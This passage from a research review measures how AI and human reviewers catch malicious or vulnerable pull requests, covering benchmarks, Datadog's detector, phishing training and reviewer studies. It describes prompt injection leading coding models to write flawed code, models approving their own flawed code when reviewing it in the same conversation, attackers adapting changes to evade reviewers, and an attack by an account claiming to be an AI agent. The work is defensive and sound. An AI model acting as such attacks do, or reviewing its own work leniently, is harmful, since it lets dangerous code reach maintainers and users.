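PRGuard also limits what a pull request author's text can make the reviewer do. It never runs the submitted code or lets a pull request direct it to outside websites. One step identifies possible vulnerabilities and another looks for evidence of each. A fixed rule then blocks the change if a vulnerability is established, leaves a comment if one is doubtful, and approves the change otherwise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hostile text can still influence the model's judgement within these steps.

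### Do the author and the reviewer share blind spots?

Companies can use the same language model, or a similar one, to write code and to review it. A second check helps most when it fails in different cases from the first. If two checks each miss 30% of flaws and their misses are independent, only 9% of flaws get past both, but if they miss exactly the same flaws, 30% do.

Programs written by different models tend to fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program. Coding agents produced 48 usable versions, which the researchers ran on a million test cases. At least two versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many versions contained the same geometric mistake. The programs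 written by humans in 1986 also tended to fail together.

Still, when Ron and colleagues let three versions vote on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very poor version. Without it, single versions would have averaged about 173 failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model had written all five.

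These two studies concern writing code, and a model may still recognise a mistake it tends to make when reviewing code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly on 116 programming problems. One model wrote a program, and a reviewer, without running it, then returned it unchanged or corrected.

| Written by | Reviewed by | Correct before review | Correct after review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
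|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 often corrected its own mistakes, fixing 21 of its 33 faulty programs. Claude fixed five more of them. But a different reviewer was not always better, since GPT-5.5 broke more of Claude's programs than it fixed. The reviewer's ability seems to matter at least as much as whether it is a different model from the one that wrote the code.

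*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) also found mixed results, using 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer. The study is small, and a single review by the original model found between 29 and 56 errors, depending on the run.

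Models can also be more lenient when they review code in the same conversation where they wrote it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared these reviews with reviews of the same code in a new conversation. Some of the code contained security flaws because the model had followed a prompt injection. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such code in the original conversation as in a new one. Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself cause this bias, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce it.

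Models may also favour their own code for its style. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found that Claude Haiku chose its own programs over DeepSeek's in 75% of comparisons, while two other models chose Haiku's in about 64%. When the researchers removed differences in style, no clear self-preference remained.

A company that uses one model for both jobs should therefore at least start each review in a new conversation. A capable second model will probably catch some additional flaws, but its approval is not fully independent evidence. Most of these experiments tested ordinary mistakes, so they give little indication of how much a second model helps against someone trying to deceive both. A hostile bug report that misled the agent that wrote the code could also mislead a reviewer that reads it, even if the reviewer uses a different model.

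## Benchmarks: how often automated reviewers catch malicious changes

Researchers test automated reviewers by giving them code changes with known flaws and counting how many of the flaws they find. A fixed set of such changes is called a benchmark, and the result depends heavily on which changes it contains and what counts as a success. Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 papers for *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* and criticised the field for using poorly suited scoring methods and for rarely running code to check a reviewer's conclusions.

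Most of the benchmarks discussed here test whether a reviewer finds vulnerabilities, accidental or deliberate. The other two concentrate on code written to do harm. One consists of attacks that researchers planted in open-source projects, and the second is a test by Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software.

### Verdict and diagnosis in MalPR-Bench

MalPR-Bench, which Chen and colleagues published in August 2026, contains 89 vulnerable pull requests and 50 harmless ones from 44 repositories. Each harmless pull request contains the complete fix for one of the vulnerable ones, so a reviewer can't score well by rejecting everything that touches security.

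The researchers wrote down the correct answer to each case before grading any reviews. The answer names the vulnerability, lists acceptable ways to describe it and specifies what evidence in the code would prove it. Each review then gets three scores, which are either 1 or 0:

- **Verdict (V):** the reviewer blocked the change.
- **Identification (I):** the review described the actual vulnerability, including the affected behaviour, the missing or broken protection and the consequence.
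- **Evidence (E):** the review also pointed to the code that proves it.

The product A = V × I × E is 1 only if the reviewer blocked the change for the right reason and proved it. A vague label such as "authorisation issue" does not count as identification, because a developer could not work out from it what to fix. Two language models graded the reviews without information about which system had written them. People settled the cases where the two grades differed and checked some of the cases where they matched.

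The researchers could run CodeRabbit on only 31 of the vulnerable pull requests because of its cost and usage limits. They counted any serious security finding from CodeRabbit as a block.

| Reviewer | Blocked | Identified the real flaw | Also proved it | Blocked with the right reason and proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | 24 of 31 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| PRGuard with DeepSeek | 22 of 31 | 22 | 20 | 19 |

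CodeRabbit would have come out slightly ahead if the benchmark had scored only verdicts, but it gave a reason unrelated to the real flaw for 8 of its 24 blocks. Fixing the reported problem would leave the real flaw in place, as in the checkpoint example, though the block does give a person time to examine the change.

CodeRabbit was weakest at identifying missing security checks. In 17 of the cases, the harmful behaviour was visible in the code, and each reviewer identified 13 of those flaws. The other 14 lacked a necessary check. Both reviewers blocked nine of these changes, but PRGuard identified nine of the flaws and CodeRabbit only three.

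The location of the evidence also mattered, for the reasons given in the section on theory. CodeRabbit identified 16 of the 24 flaws that a reviewer could prove from the files the pull request touched, and none of the seven that needed evidence from other files. With only seven cases, the true detection rate for those flaws could be up to about 35%, but a difference this large between the two groups would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.002).

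Chen and colleagues also ran CodeQL with its standard security queries, which applied to 21 of the 31 cases. It raised one serious but unrelated alert and found none of the real flaws. Many of the cases depend on project-specific rules, such as which users may open a record, that standard queries don't cover. A company that relies on CodeQL alone would need to write its own queries for those rules.

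### How PRGuard reviews a change

PRGuard collects evidence before it looks for vulnerabilities. The order matters because a model that settles on a theory too early may retrieve only code that fits it.

1. Ordinary software, without a language model, collects code related to the change, such as the functions that call it and similar functions with security checks.
2. A language model describes what the change does and marks anything it cannot establish as unknown.
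3. The system compares this description with 21 known kinds of flaw and retrieves any further code that a match suggests examining. It also makes a separate list of code to examine based on the change alone, in case the matches are irrelevant.
4. The model proposes specific vulnerabilities, explains how an attacker could use each one and notes what evidence is missing.
5. In a separate step, the model checks each proposal against the code and accepts, downgrades or rejects it.
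6. A fixed rule turns the results into a verdict, and the model writes the review without being able to change that verdict.

Chen and colleagues derived the 21 kinds of flaw from 14 of the 89 vulnerable pull requests and excluded those 14 from the results. A typical review took one to three minutes.

PRGuard's full process helped models catch missing checks. On 12 such cases, GPT-5.5 blocked one change when it saw only the diff, and for the wrong reason, while DeepSeek blocked none. As part of PRGuard, GPT-5.5 blocked six and DeepSeek blocked five.

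On a partly overlapping set of 19 cases, PRGuard's process mainly helped the models prove flaws. With it, GPT-5.5 proved 12 flaws, up from 6, and identified 14, up from 13. PRGuard adds several steps at once, so these comparisons cannot show which one makes the difference.

### Why the mix of cases changes the score

PRGuard's results on the cases it did not discover itself vary greatly with how the researchers made them:

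| Source of the vulnerable change | Cases | Identified with GPT-5.5 | Identified with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete fixes in project histories | 19 | 14 | 12 |
| A published fix with one part left out | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| A published fix with a protection reversed | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Total | 63 | 54 | 52 |

With both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, PRGuard identified all 37 flaws in the largest group, where the diff shows a protection being removed. Excluding that group lowers the share of flaws identified from 86% to 65% with GPT-5.5 and from 83% to 58% with DeepSeek.

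Automated reviewers sometimes identified a flaw correctly but did not block the change. In the largest group, PRGuard with GPT-5.5 described all 37 flaws but gave sufficient evidence and blocked the change in only 26 cases. A team that merges whatever the tool doesn't block would have let the rest through.

### The twelve cases that PRGuard discovered

Twelve of the 31 cases in the comparison with CodeRabbit are vulnerabilities that PRGuard itself found, using GPT-5.5. The researchers started with about 890 changes from project histories, and a language model picked about 80 that seemed worth a full review. PRGuard blocked 19 of those. The researchers confirmed 14 of the flaws in the source code and demonstrated working attacks for 12. One of them would have let anyone who could register on a website take over an administrator's account.

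These finds are valuable, but they make a biased test because a flaw that PRGuard could not find could not be included. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the GPT-5.5 version out of their main comparison. The DeepSeek version reviewed the cases independently but used the same steps and list of flaws, so it probably shares some of the advantage.

Separating the two groups of cases changes the picture:

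| Cases | CodeRabbit blocked | CodeRabbit identified | PRGuard with DeepSeek blocked | PRGuard with DeepSeek identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 that PRGuard discovered | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 19 others | 14 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

On the 19 other cases, the two reviewers identified the same number of flaws. CodeRabbit blocked 12 cases with the right reason and proof, and PRGuard blocked 9. PRGuard's lead therefore comes entirely from cases that an earlier version of PRGuard had selected.

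CodeRabbit also gave wrong reasons less often in the 19 other cases, for 2 of its 14 blocks, compared with 6 of 10 in the discovered cases. A reviewer can correctly block a change for the wrong reason, but the benchmark gives only a rough idea of how often this happens.

### False alarms on harmless changes

PRGuard blocked 5 of the 50 harmless pull requests with GPT-5.5 and 4 with DeepSeek, for false positive rates of 10% and 8%. With so few cases, the true rates could be from about 3% to 21%. CodeRabbit blocked none, but the researchers tested it on only six.

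At these rates, a company with 1,000 harmless pull requests a week would have 80 to 100 of them blocked by mistake. The real number would probably be lower, because all 50 harmless changes in the benchmark repair a security problem. They involve code where a reviewer might reasonably suspect a problem, and most everyday changes do not. Nobody has run PRGuard on a large sample of ordinary pull requests to measure how much lower the number would be.

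### GitHub Copilot in 2025 and since

Published results for commercial reviewers can be out of date by the time they appear. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2026) reports a test from early 2025, when Copilot's review feature was still a preview. The test used seven collections of deliberately vulnerable code containing hundreds of documented flaws. Copilot made fewer than 20 comments, mostly about spelling and style, and flagged none of the critical vulnerabilities. It reviewed 1,011 files from an application designed to teach web security and commented only on one typing error.

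Some of these pull requests contained an entire application, far more code than a normal change, which may have put Copilot at a disadvantage. Size doesn't fully explain the results, though, because Copilot also skipped some files and missed the flaws in two test cases of only nine files each. Its reviews were also inconsistent. When Amro and Alalfi had it review one project twice, it made no comments the first time and seven the second.

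Copilot's reviewer has improved. In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) planted attacks in ten open-source projects. In the simplest version of their test, Copilot's reviewer flagged 61% to 64% of the attacks, and Anthropic's Claude Code flagged up to 79%.

GitHub (2026) added a command to the Copilot app in July that scans a developer's current changes for common security flaws. GitHub's *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* (2026) reports that findings from an AI scanner now appear next to CodeQL's alerts, including for programming languages that CodeQL does not cover. GitHub's *AI-powered security detections* describes these findings as advisory. They cannot block a merge, so they protect a project only if someone reads them and acts on them.

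Experiments from 2024 and 2025 also point to rapid progress. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* uses 2,315 pieces of code from developers' conversations with ChatGPT, in which researchers confirmed 56 vulnerabilities by hand. In October 2024, a model detected and repaired about 50% of flaws. By September 2025, newer models detected and repaired 75% to 80%. Of the 56 flaws, GPT-4.1 detected 46, Claude Opus 4.1 detected 45 and GPT-5 detected 44.

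This test was probably easier than real review, because the researchers first used static analysis tools to find candidate flaws. The test would therefore have left out vulnerabilities that such tools cannot detect, such as a missing permission check specific to one project. The models also raised false alarms. For example, they reported several possible vulnerabilities in a file containing only one harmless line, which wrote a message to an error log.

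### Results for late-2026 models

The most recent results come from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, published in October. Their benchmark, SecPRBench, contains 265 changes from nine major projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all are the original changes that introduced a vulnerability, whereas Chen and colleagues made most of theirs from later fixes. Each reviewer received the diff, the developer's description and the full repository, with no hint about the flaw. A finding counted only if it explained the cause, so these are rates of correct diagnosis:

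| Model | Flaws found, of 265 | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 | 76.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 luna | 147 | 55.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 32.5% |
| All eight together | 242 | 91.3% |

The differences among the top four are small enough to be due to chance, but the improvement from one generation to the next is too large for that. GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol had missed, and overlooked only four that the older model had found. Good review is also getting cheaper. GPT-6 luna did about as well as GPT-5.6 sol at roughly $0.02 per review instead of $0.74.

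All eight models missed the same 23 of the 265 flaws. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all eight missing a particular flaw would have been about 0.02%, and probably no flaw would have escaped all of them. This supports the evidence in the previous section that different models share blind spots. A second reviewer helps somewhat, and in this test three of the leading models together found about nine in ten flaws, but adding more models brought almost no further gain.

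In 68% of cases where a model missed a flaw, it commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. In one case from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, all eight models commented on the right file, but several misdiagnosed the error. A benchmark that checked only the location of a comment would have counted these misses as successes.

The position of the correct finding also matters, since developers may not read a long list. Even the four best models listed the correct finding first in only about half of all cases.

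Models found nearly three in four memory errors, in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of a computer's memory, but only about half of the logic errors. The detection rate also fell when the cause was spread across files, from about 70% for one file to under 40% for five or more. These patterns fit the results from MalPR-Bench, but the two benchmarks use different kinds of software, so their detection rates are not directly comparable.

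Two security review tools had opposite effects on detection rates. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered the share of flaws that GPT-5.6 sol found from 55.8% to 47.5%, mainly because the model more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate by 7.7 percentage points on the tasks it completed, but it cost about ten times as much and gave developers more findings to read.

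Claude Opus 5.5 graded all the answers, including its own, although a second model agreed with 96.9% of its decisions. The flaws are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Yang and colleagues found no clear difference in results between flaws fixed before and after the models' training data ended, but the comparison was not precise enough to rule one out.

The benchmark also provides no false positive rate. The researchers gave the models repaired versions of all 265 changes, and no finding counted as a correct diagnosis of the removed flaw. The models made many other comments on the repaired code, but nobody checked how many were right.

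### Airbnb's own past vulnerabilities

Public benchmarks contain few of the flaws that are specific to one company's software. To test reviewers on such flaws, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, used vulnerabilities that their employer, Airbnb, had already fixed. Outside researchers, hired testers or Airbnb's engineers had reported each one. For 40 of them, the team gave a reviewer the pull request that had introduced the flaw, along with the instructions that Airbnb uses in practice. In a second test, reviewers searched existing code for 49 known flaws.

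| Model | Found in the original pull request | Found in existing code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

With so few cases, only the difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on pull requests is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The rates are lower than the best ones on SecPRBench, possibly because the models are older or because the flaws include many authorisation errors in private code.

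When the models missed the flaw in a pull request, they usually reported nothing at all. This happened in 74% of misses for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and in 90% for Opus 4.7. In 12 of the 40 reviews, Opus 4.7 opened no files beyond the diff. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri think the most likely reason the models reported nothing is their instructions, which were to report only problems that the change itself introduced and to prefer missing a theoretical issue to raising a false alarm. The instructions for searching existing code were broader, and all the models examined about twice as much.

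Companies have good reason to ask for fewer alerts, since developers ignore noisy tools. But the results suggest that this instruction can keep a model from reporting much of what it can find. A company could lose fewer findings by leaving the instruction out of the first review and checking the results in a second step, much as PRGuard does.

A reviewer can also notice something odd without recognizing that it is dangerous. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 called a piece of code an unconventional approach, while GPT-5.5 concluded that the same code let anyone, without logging in, carry out a privileged operation on behalf of any user.

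Airbnb's test measures only detection. The researchers did not score findings that matched no known flaw, because these might have been false alarms or real problems that nobody had reported yet.

### Datadog's detector for malicious code

Datadog uses a language model to classify its own pull requests, nearly 10,000 a week, as harmless or malicious, and also offers this detector to customers. Datadog's *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* (Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues) reports that in 2025 the detector had an accuracy above 99.3%, a balanced accuracy above 93.5% and a false positive rate of 0.03%. The test set contained hundreds of pull requests, including real attacks, simulated attacks and harmless changes.

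Accuracy is the share of all changes that the detector sorts correctly. When most changes are harmless, a detector can score well without catching anything. If 5% of a test set is malicious, a detector that passes everything has an accuracy of 95%. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by giving equal weight to both kinds of change:

balanced accuracy = (detection rate + share of harmless changes passed) / 2

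With a false positive rate of 0.03%, the detector passes 99.97% of harmless changes. A balanced accuracy of 93.5% then means it catches 2 × 93.5% − 99.97%, or about 87%, of malicious changes. Datadog gives only a minimum for the balanced accuracy, so the true detection rate may be higher. Even with "above 99.3%" accuracy, though, the detector could miss about one malicious change in eight.

Lamb and colleagues also report that the detector caught every malicious commit in their collection linked to known npm package compromises. They improved its instructions over several months using a growing set of examples and do not describe a separate set held back for the final test. The detector may do worse on attacks unlike those examples.

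The false positive rate of 0.03% is the most impressive figure, given that an early version of the detector wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless changes. A test with a few hundred changes is too small to establish a rate that low, since one false alarm among 690 would be 0.14%. The rate more likely comes from the months when Datadog ran the detector on all its pull requests and staff checked every alert.

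How useful such a detector is depends on how common attacks are. The next table assumes a detection rate of 87%, a false positive rate of 0.03% and 100,000 pull requests, which Datadog would receive in about ten weeks:

| Malicious changes | Caught, on average | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87 | 30 | 74% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 30 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.87 | 30 | 3% |

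If one change in 100,000 were malicious, the security team would have to review about 30 false alarms to find it, assuming the detector caught it. That is three false alarms a week at Datadog, which is manageable. At PRGuard's false positive rates on MalPR-Bench, Datadog would get 800 to 1,000 a week, though its ordinary changes would probably set off fewer alarms than the benchmark's harmless cases.

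Datadog has since added a second stage. A cheap model screens every change, and a more capable one investigates any that look suspicious, for example by checking the author's history and the packages the change brings in. Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues tested this on 690 changes in *From single pull requests to full software packages*. Accuracy rose from 97.4% to 99.86%, and false alarms fell from 17 to none. These figures imply that the reviewer missed about one malicious change both with and without the second stage. The detection rate can't be calculated without knowing how many of the 690 changes were malicious. The true false-alarm rate could also still be 0.4% or more, because the test included at most 690 harmless changes.

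The company now also applies the system to published software packages. The system detected 95.5% of a collection of confirmed malicious packages. In May 2026, it flagged a malicious update to node-ipc, a JavaScript package, within five minutes, and Datadog's customers received the warning less than 50 minutes later. This detection is better evidence of practical value than another test on old attacks would be, but one case is not enough to estimate how often the system catches new attacks.

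### A correct alert that came too late

A detector can correctly flag an attack but do so too late to prevent it. On 27 February 2026, an account that claimed to be an AI agent opened a malicious pull request in one of Datadog's public repositories. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, reports that the automated build system ran the attacker's code 17 seconds after the pull request appeared, and Datadog's detector raised an alert 33 seconds after it appeared.

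That first attempt failed, but a second one 18 minutes later worked, and the attacker added a harmless commit to a new branch of the repository. Restrictions on the build system's permissions kept the attacker from changing the main version of the software or its releases. Benchmarks score whether a reviewer reaches the right answer, but usually not whether it does so before the code runs. For review to stop such attacks, a company must keep untrusted code from running with permissions an attacker could use until the review is complete.

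### Attack frequency and adaptation

Benchmarks cannot show how often real attacks occur, because researchers decide how many vulnerable changes to include. In MalPR-Bench, for example, 64% of the pull requests are vulnerable. Companies can examine their own past incidents, as Airbnb did, but those records contain only the flaws that someone eventually found.

None of these benchmarks tested human reviewers on the same changes. All the rates come from fixed sets of changes, but Wang and colleagues found that detection falls when attackers adapt their changes to avoid it. A determined attacker would therefore probably succeed more often than in the benchmarks.

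## Studies of people: how well employees and code reviewers spot attacks

When filters and automated reviewers miss an attack, the next check is usually a person, either a colleague who reads the email or a developer who approves the code. Researchers have measured how well people spot attacks in both roles, and how training, reminders and AI tools affect their performance.

### Phishing training at UC San Diego Health

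Many organisations send their staff simulated phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks, a practice called embedded training. Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested it on 19,789 employees of a large American healthcare organisation over eight months of 2023 (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025).

The trial randomly divided employees into five groups of nearly 4,000 each. Everyone received one simulated phishing email a month from a set of ten, in varying order, so the researchers could separate the effect of training from the effect of an easier or harder email. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw an ordinary error page. In the other four groups, anyone who clicked got a lesson, either a page to read or an interactive exercise, about either phishing in general or the email they had just clicked on.

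Employees in the training groups clicked an average of 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The difference is statistically significant, but in an office of 200 it would prevent only three or four clicks per phishing email. The email itself mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. On the vacation email, the control group's click rate was 31.0%. The best of the four training groups had a rate of 29.9%, two had rates of at least 30.6%, and one did worse than the control group.

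Over half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Embedded training also reaches few people at a time, because only the recipients who click, typically about 10%, see the lesson. Many employees who avoided the early emails clicked on later ones. The share who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth, and hundreds of people clicked on the eighth email after avoiding the first seven.

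Employees who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who had received one but not completed it. Ho and colleagues think the lesson itself probably helped, because employees who finished the reading-only version had no such advantage. But careful people may also have been more likely to finish the interactive version, since it required them to answer every question.

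The organisation also requires a security course every year. Employees who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue. This comparison doesn't include anyone who never took the course, so it can't rule out a benefit that lasts more than a year. Such a benefit seems unlikely, though, because in earlier studies people's scores on security quizzes fell back to their old level within four or five months.

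### Why studies of training disagree

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) is much more encouraging. It reports that susceptibility to phishing fell by 52% within six to eight months of simulated emails with immediate feedback. Because this fall was measured over time, other changes during the year could have contributed. New employees made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of successful phishing, and susceptibility dropped in the summer, when many people were on holiday. Random assignment to groups and adjustments for the month reduced these problems but did not eliminate them.

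The difficulty of the emails can also change the result. If an organisation had sent San Diego's vacation email in January and password email in August, clicks would have fallen by about 94% without any employee learning anything. Only a comparison with untrained employees who receive the same emails can separate this effect from learning.

Workplace trials with such a comparison have found small benefits at best. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that embedded training made people more likely to fall for later phishing. A smaller study by Lain's team, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that training helped slightly. But employees who got only an email warning them of the consequences of failing again did just as well, so the benefit may come mostly from being reminded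 of phishing. The team also warns that training can make employees overconfident.

Laboratory studies have generally found training more effective, probably because volunteers pay attention. In one that Ho and colleagues cite, participants spent 15 minutes on the training, whereas at San Diego more than three quarters of sessions lasted less than a minute. Better training might therefore work if employees did it, but no one has yet shown how to get a whole workforce to do it.

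### Employees who report phishing

Lain and colleagues had more success with employee reports of suspicious emails. These reports let the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly, with a workload it could handle, and employees kept reporting over long periods.

Reporting can work even if most people are poor at spotting phishing, because a single report may be enough to warn everyone else. If each recipient had a 10% chance of reporting a phishing email, and all decided independently, a message to 20 people would produce at least one report 88% of the time, compared with 10% for a message to one person. Early reports help more, because a warning comes too late for anyone who has already entered a password.

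A compromised agent that writes to one colleague at a time would therefore avoid much of this protection. Employees are also less likely to report messages from familiar senders, since people report only what they find suspicious. In the 2019 study of lateral phishing, employees failed to report almost half of the known attacks in the test months. Reporting is a good defence against mass mailings, but a company can't count on it to stop a single well-informed request for money.

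### How many code reviewers notice a vulnerability

The two best-known experiments on human review of vulnerable code come from the University of Zurich and date from 2021 and 2022, before AI agents wrote much code. In both, developers reviewed a short, unfamiliar change in Java code and did not know at first that the researchers were interested in security.

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues recruited 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review a code change that failed to check user input. Each reviewer saw one of two versions of this mistake. In the first, a user could insert commands into a database query, a well-known flaw called SQL injection. In the second, the program accepted a negative number where only positive ones made sense, which a user could exploit.

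Of the 80 reviewers who saw the textbook flaw, 52 (65%) found it, compared with 14 of the 66 (21%) who saw the less familiar one. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 20 found it, but 60 of the 146 reviewers (41%) never did. No group looked again without the warning, so some of the 20 may have benefited from the second look rather than the warning.

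The next experiment avoided this problem by giving different instructions to different people from the start. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues had 150 people review a code change with two vulnerabilities. The code could write users' passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logging flaw | Found the outdated algorithm |
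|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

A simple instruction to look for security problems raised the detection rate, averaged over both flaws, from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times. Braz and colleagues describe instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Adding a checklist to the instruction produced no statistically significant further improvement. If reviewers missed flaws independently, at least one of five reviewers without the instruction would find a given flaw about 48% of the time, less often than a single reviewer with it.

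Many reviewers who missed the flaws said they had been looking at other things, such as the code's structure, or didn't know enough to recognise the problem. Some thought security was someone else's job. One said they would assume "there would be some separate security assessment". In a company where several people and tools check each change, each reviewer can assume that another check covers security.

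Reminders about phishing had a much smaller effect, perhaps because an employee may get a phishing email weeks after a warning, whereas reviewers read the instruction immediately before they looked at the code. The code review experiments tested each person on only one change, and a reviewer who sees the same instruction on every pull request may soon stop noticing it.

These detection rates may not apply to a company's own code. A company's reviewers know the project and live with the consequences of a mistake, which should help, but they also have deadlines and other work. Both experiments used ordinary mistakes, and a flaw that an attacker tried to hide would presumably be harder to find.

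### How an AI reviewer's comments affect people

People may rely too much on an automated review, a tendency called automation bias. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) lists automation bias and fatigue among the effects of AI-written pull requests that still need controlled and field studies. The closest experiment on code review used GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. Most of the problems made the code harder to maintain, and the rest made it behave incorrectly. For each review, the developer worked unaided, started from a review by GPT-4, or started from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written the complete review themselves but presented it as automated.

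Developers who worked alone found a median of 50% of the planted problems, and so did those who started from GPT-4's review. GPT-4 had already found 42% of the problems on average, so these developers added very little to its list. If they had searched as thoroughly as the developers who worked alone, and their misses had been independent of GPT-4's, they and GPT-4 together would have found roughly 71%. They mostly looked at the lines GPT-4 had commented on, and they kept 89% of the issues it raised.

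When given the complete review, developers usually reported every planted problem. An AI reviewer can therefore help people a great deal when it is right, and the best current models find far more flaws than GPT-4 did. But people may still overlook the flaws that a better tool misses, and they may search even less if they expect it to find everything. Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers see the automated review only after finishing their own.

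That order would not save time, but neither did the automated reviews. Reviews took 42 minutes on average without help, 56 with GPT-4's review and 57 with the complete one, though the differences were not statistically significant. Developers had to read and check each comment. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments but took longer on average to close pull requests.

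Warnings may not be enough to prevent over-reliance on AI. In an experiment by Serafini and others, reported in *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), 76 people used a version of ChatGPT set up to recommend MD5, the same outdated algorithm as in the Zurich experiment. Neither warnings nor changes to the chatbot's instructions stopped people from relying on the bad advice. The participants were writing software rather than reviewing it, so the result is only indirect evidence about reviewers.

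### Labels, seniority and complexity

Developers say they are more careful with code from AI. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request. If they were still unsure about a change, 43.9% would block it if AI wrote it, compared with 19.4% if a person did.

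Experiments provide less evidence that an AI label changes decisions. In a test cited by Rahman and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. Labelling the revision as written by a person or an AI made no clear difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

In an experiment at Microsoft, reviewers rated the same code as slightly better and more secure when a very senior engineer, rather than a junior one, seemed to have written it. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 of the company's engineers each review four pieces of code in late 2025. They randomly varied the author's apparent seniority and whether the author was said to have used AI. The AI label had no detectable effect, although some participants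 may not have noticed it.

When a hijacked agent submits code under an employee's account, the employee's standing may make reviewers a little less critical. The effect in the experiment was small, and the seniority label did not change how many comments reviewers left. Butler and colleagues analysed ratings rather than how many planted bugs people found, so the experiment doesn't show that reviewers miss more flaws in a senior colleague's code.

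### How closely people read agents' pull requests

Field data can show what developers do when no researcher is watching, but only if their actions are recorded. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in popular GitHub repositories. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% had reviews only from AI agents, and 15.9% had some visible human participation.

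In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of those by human authors. Maintainers may also have read some of the rest, since they can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment.

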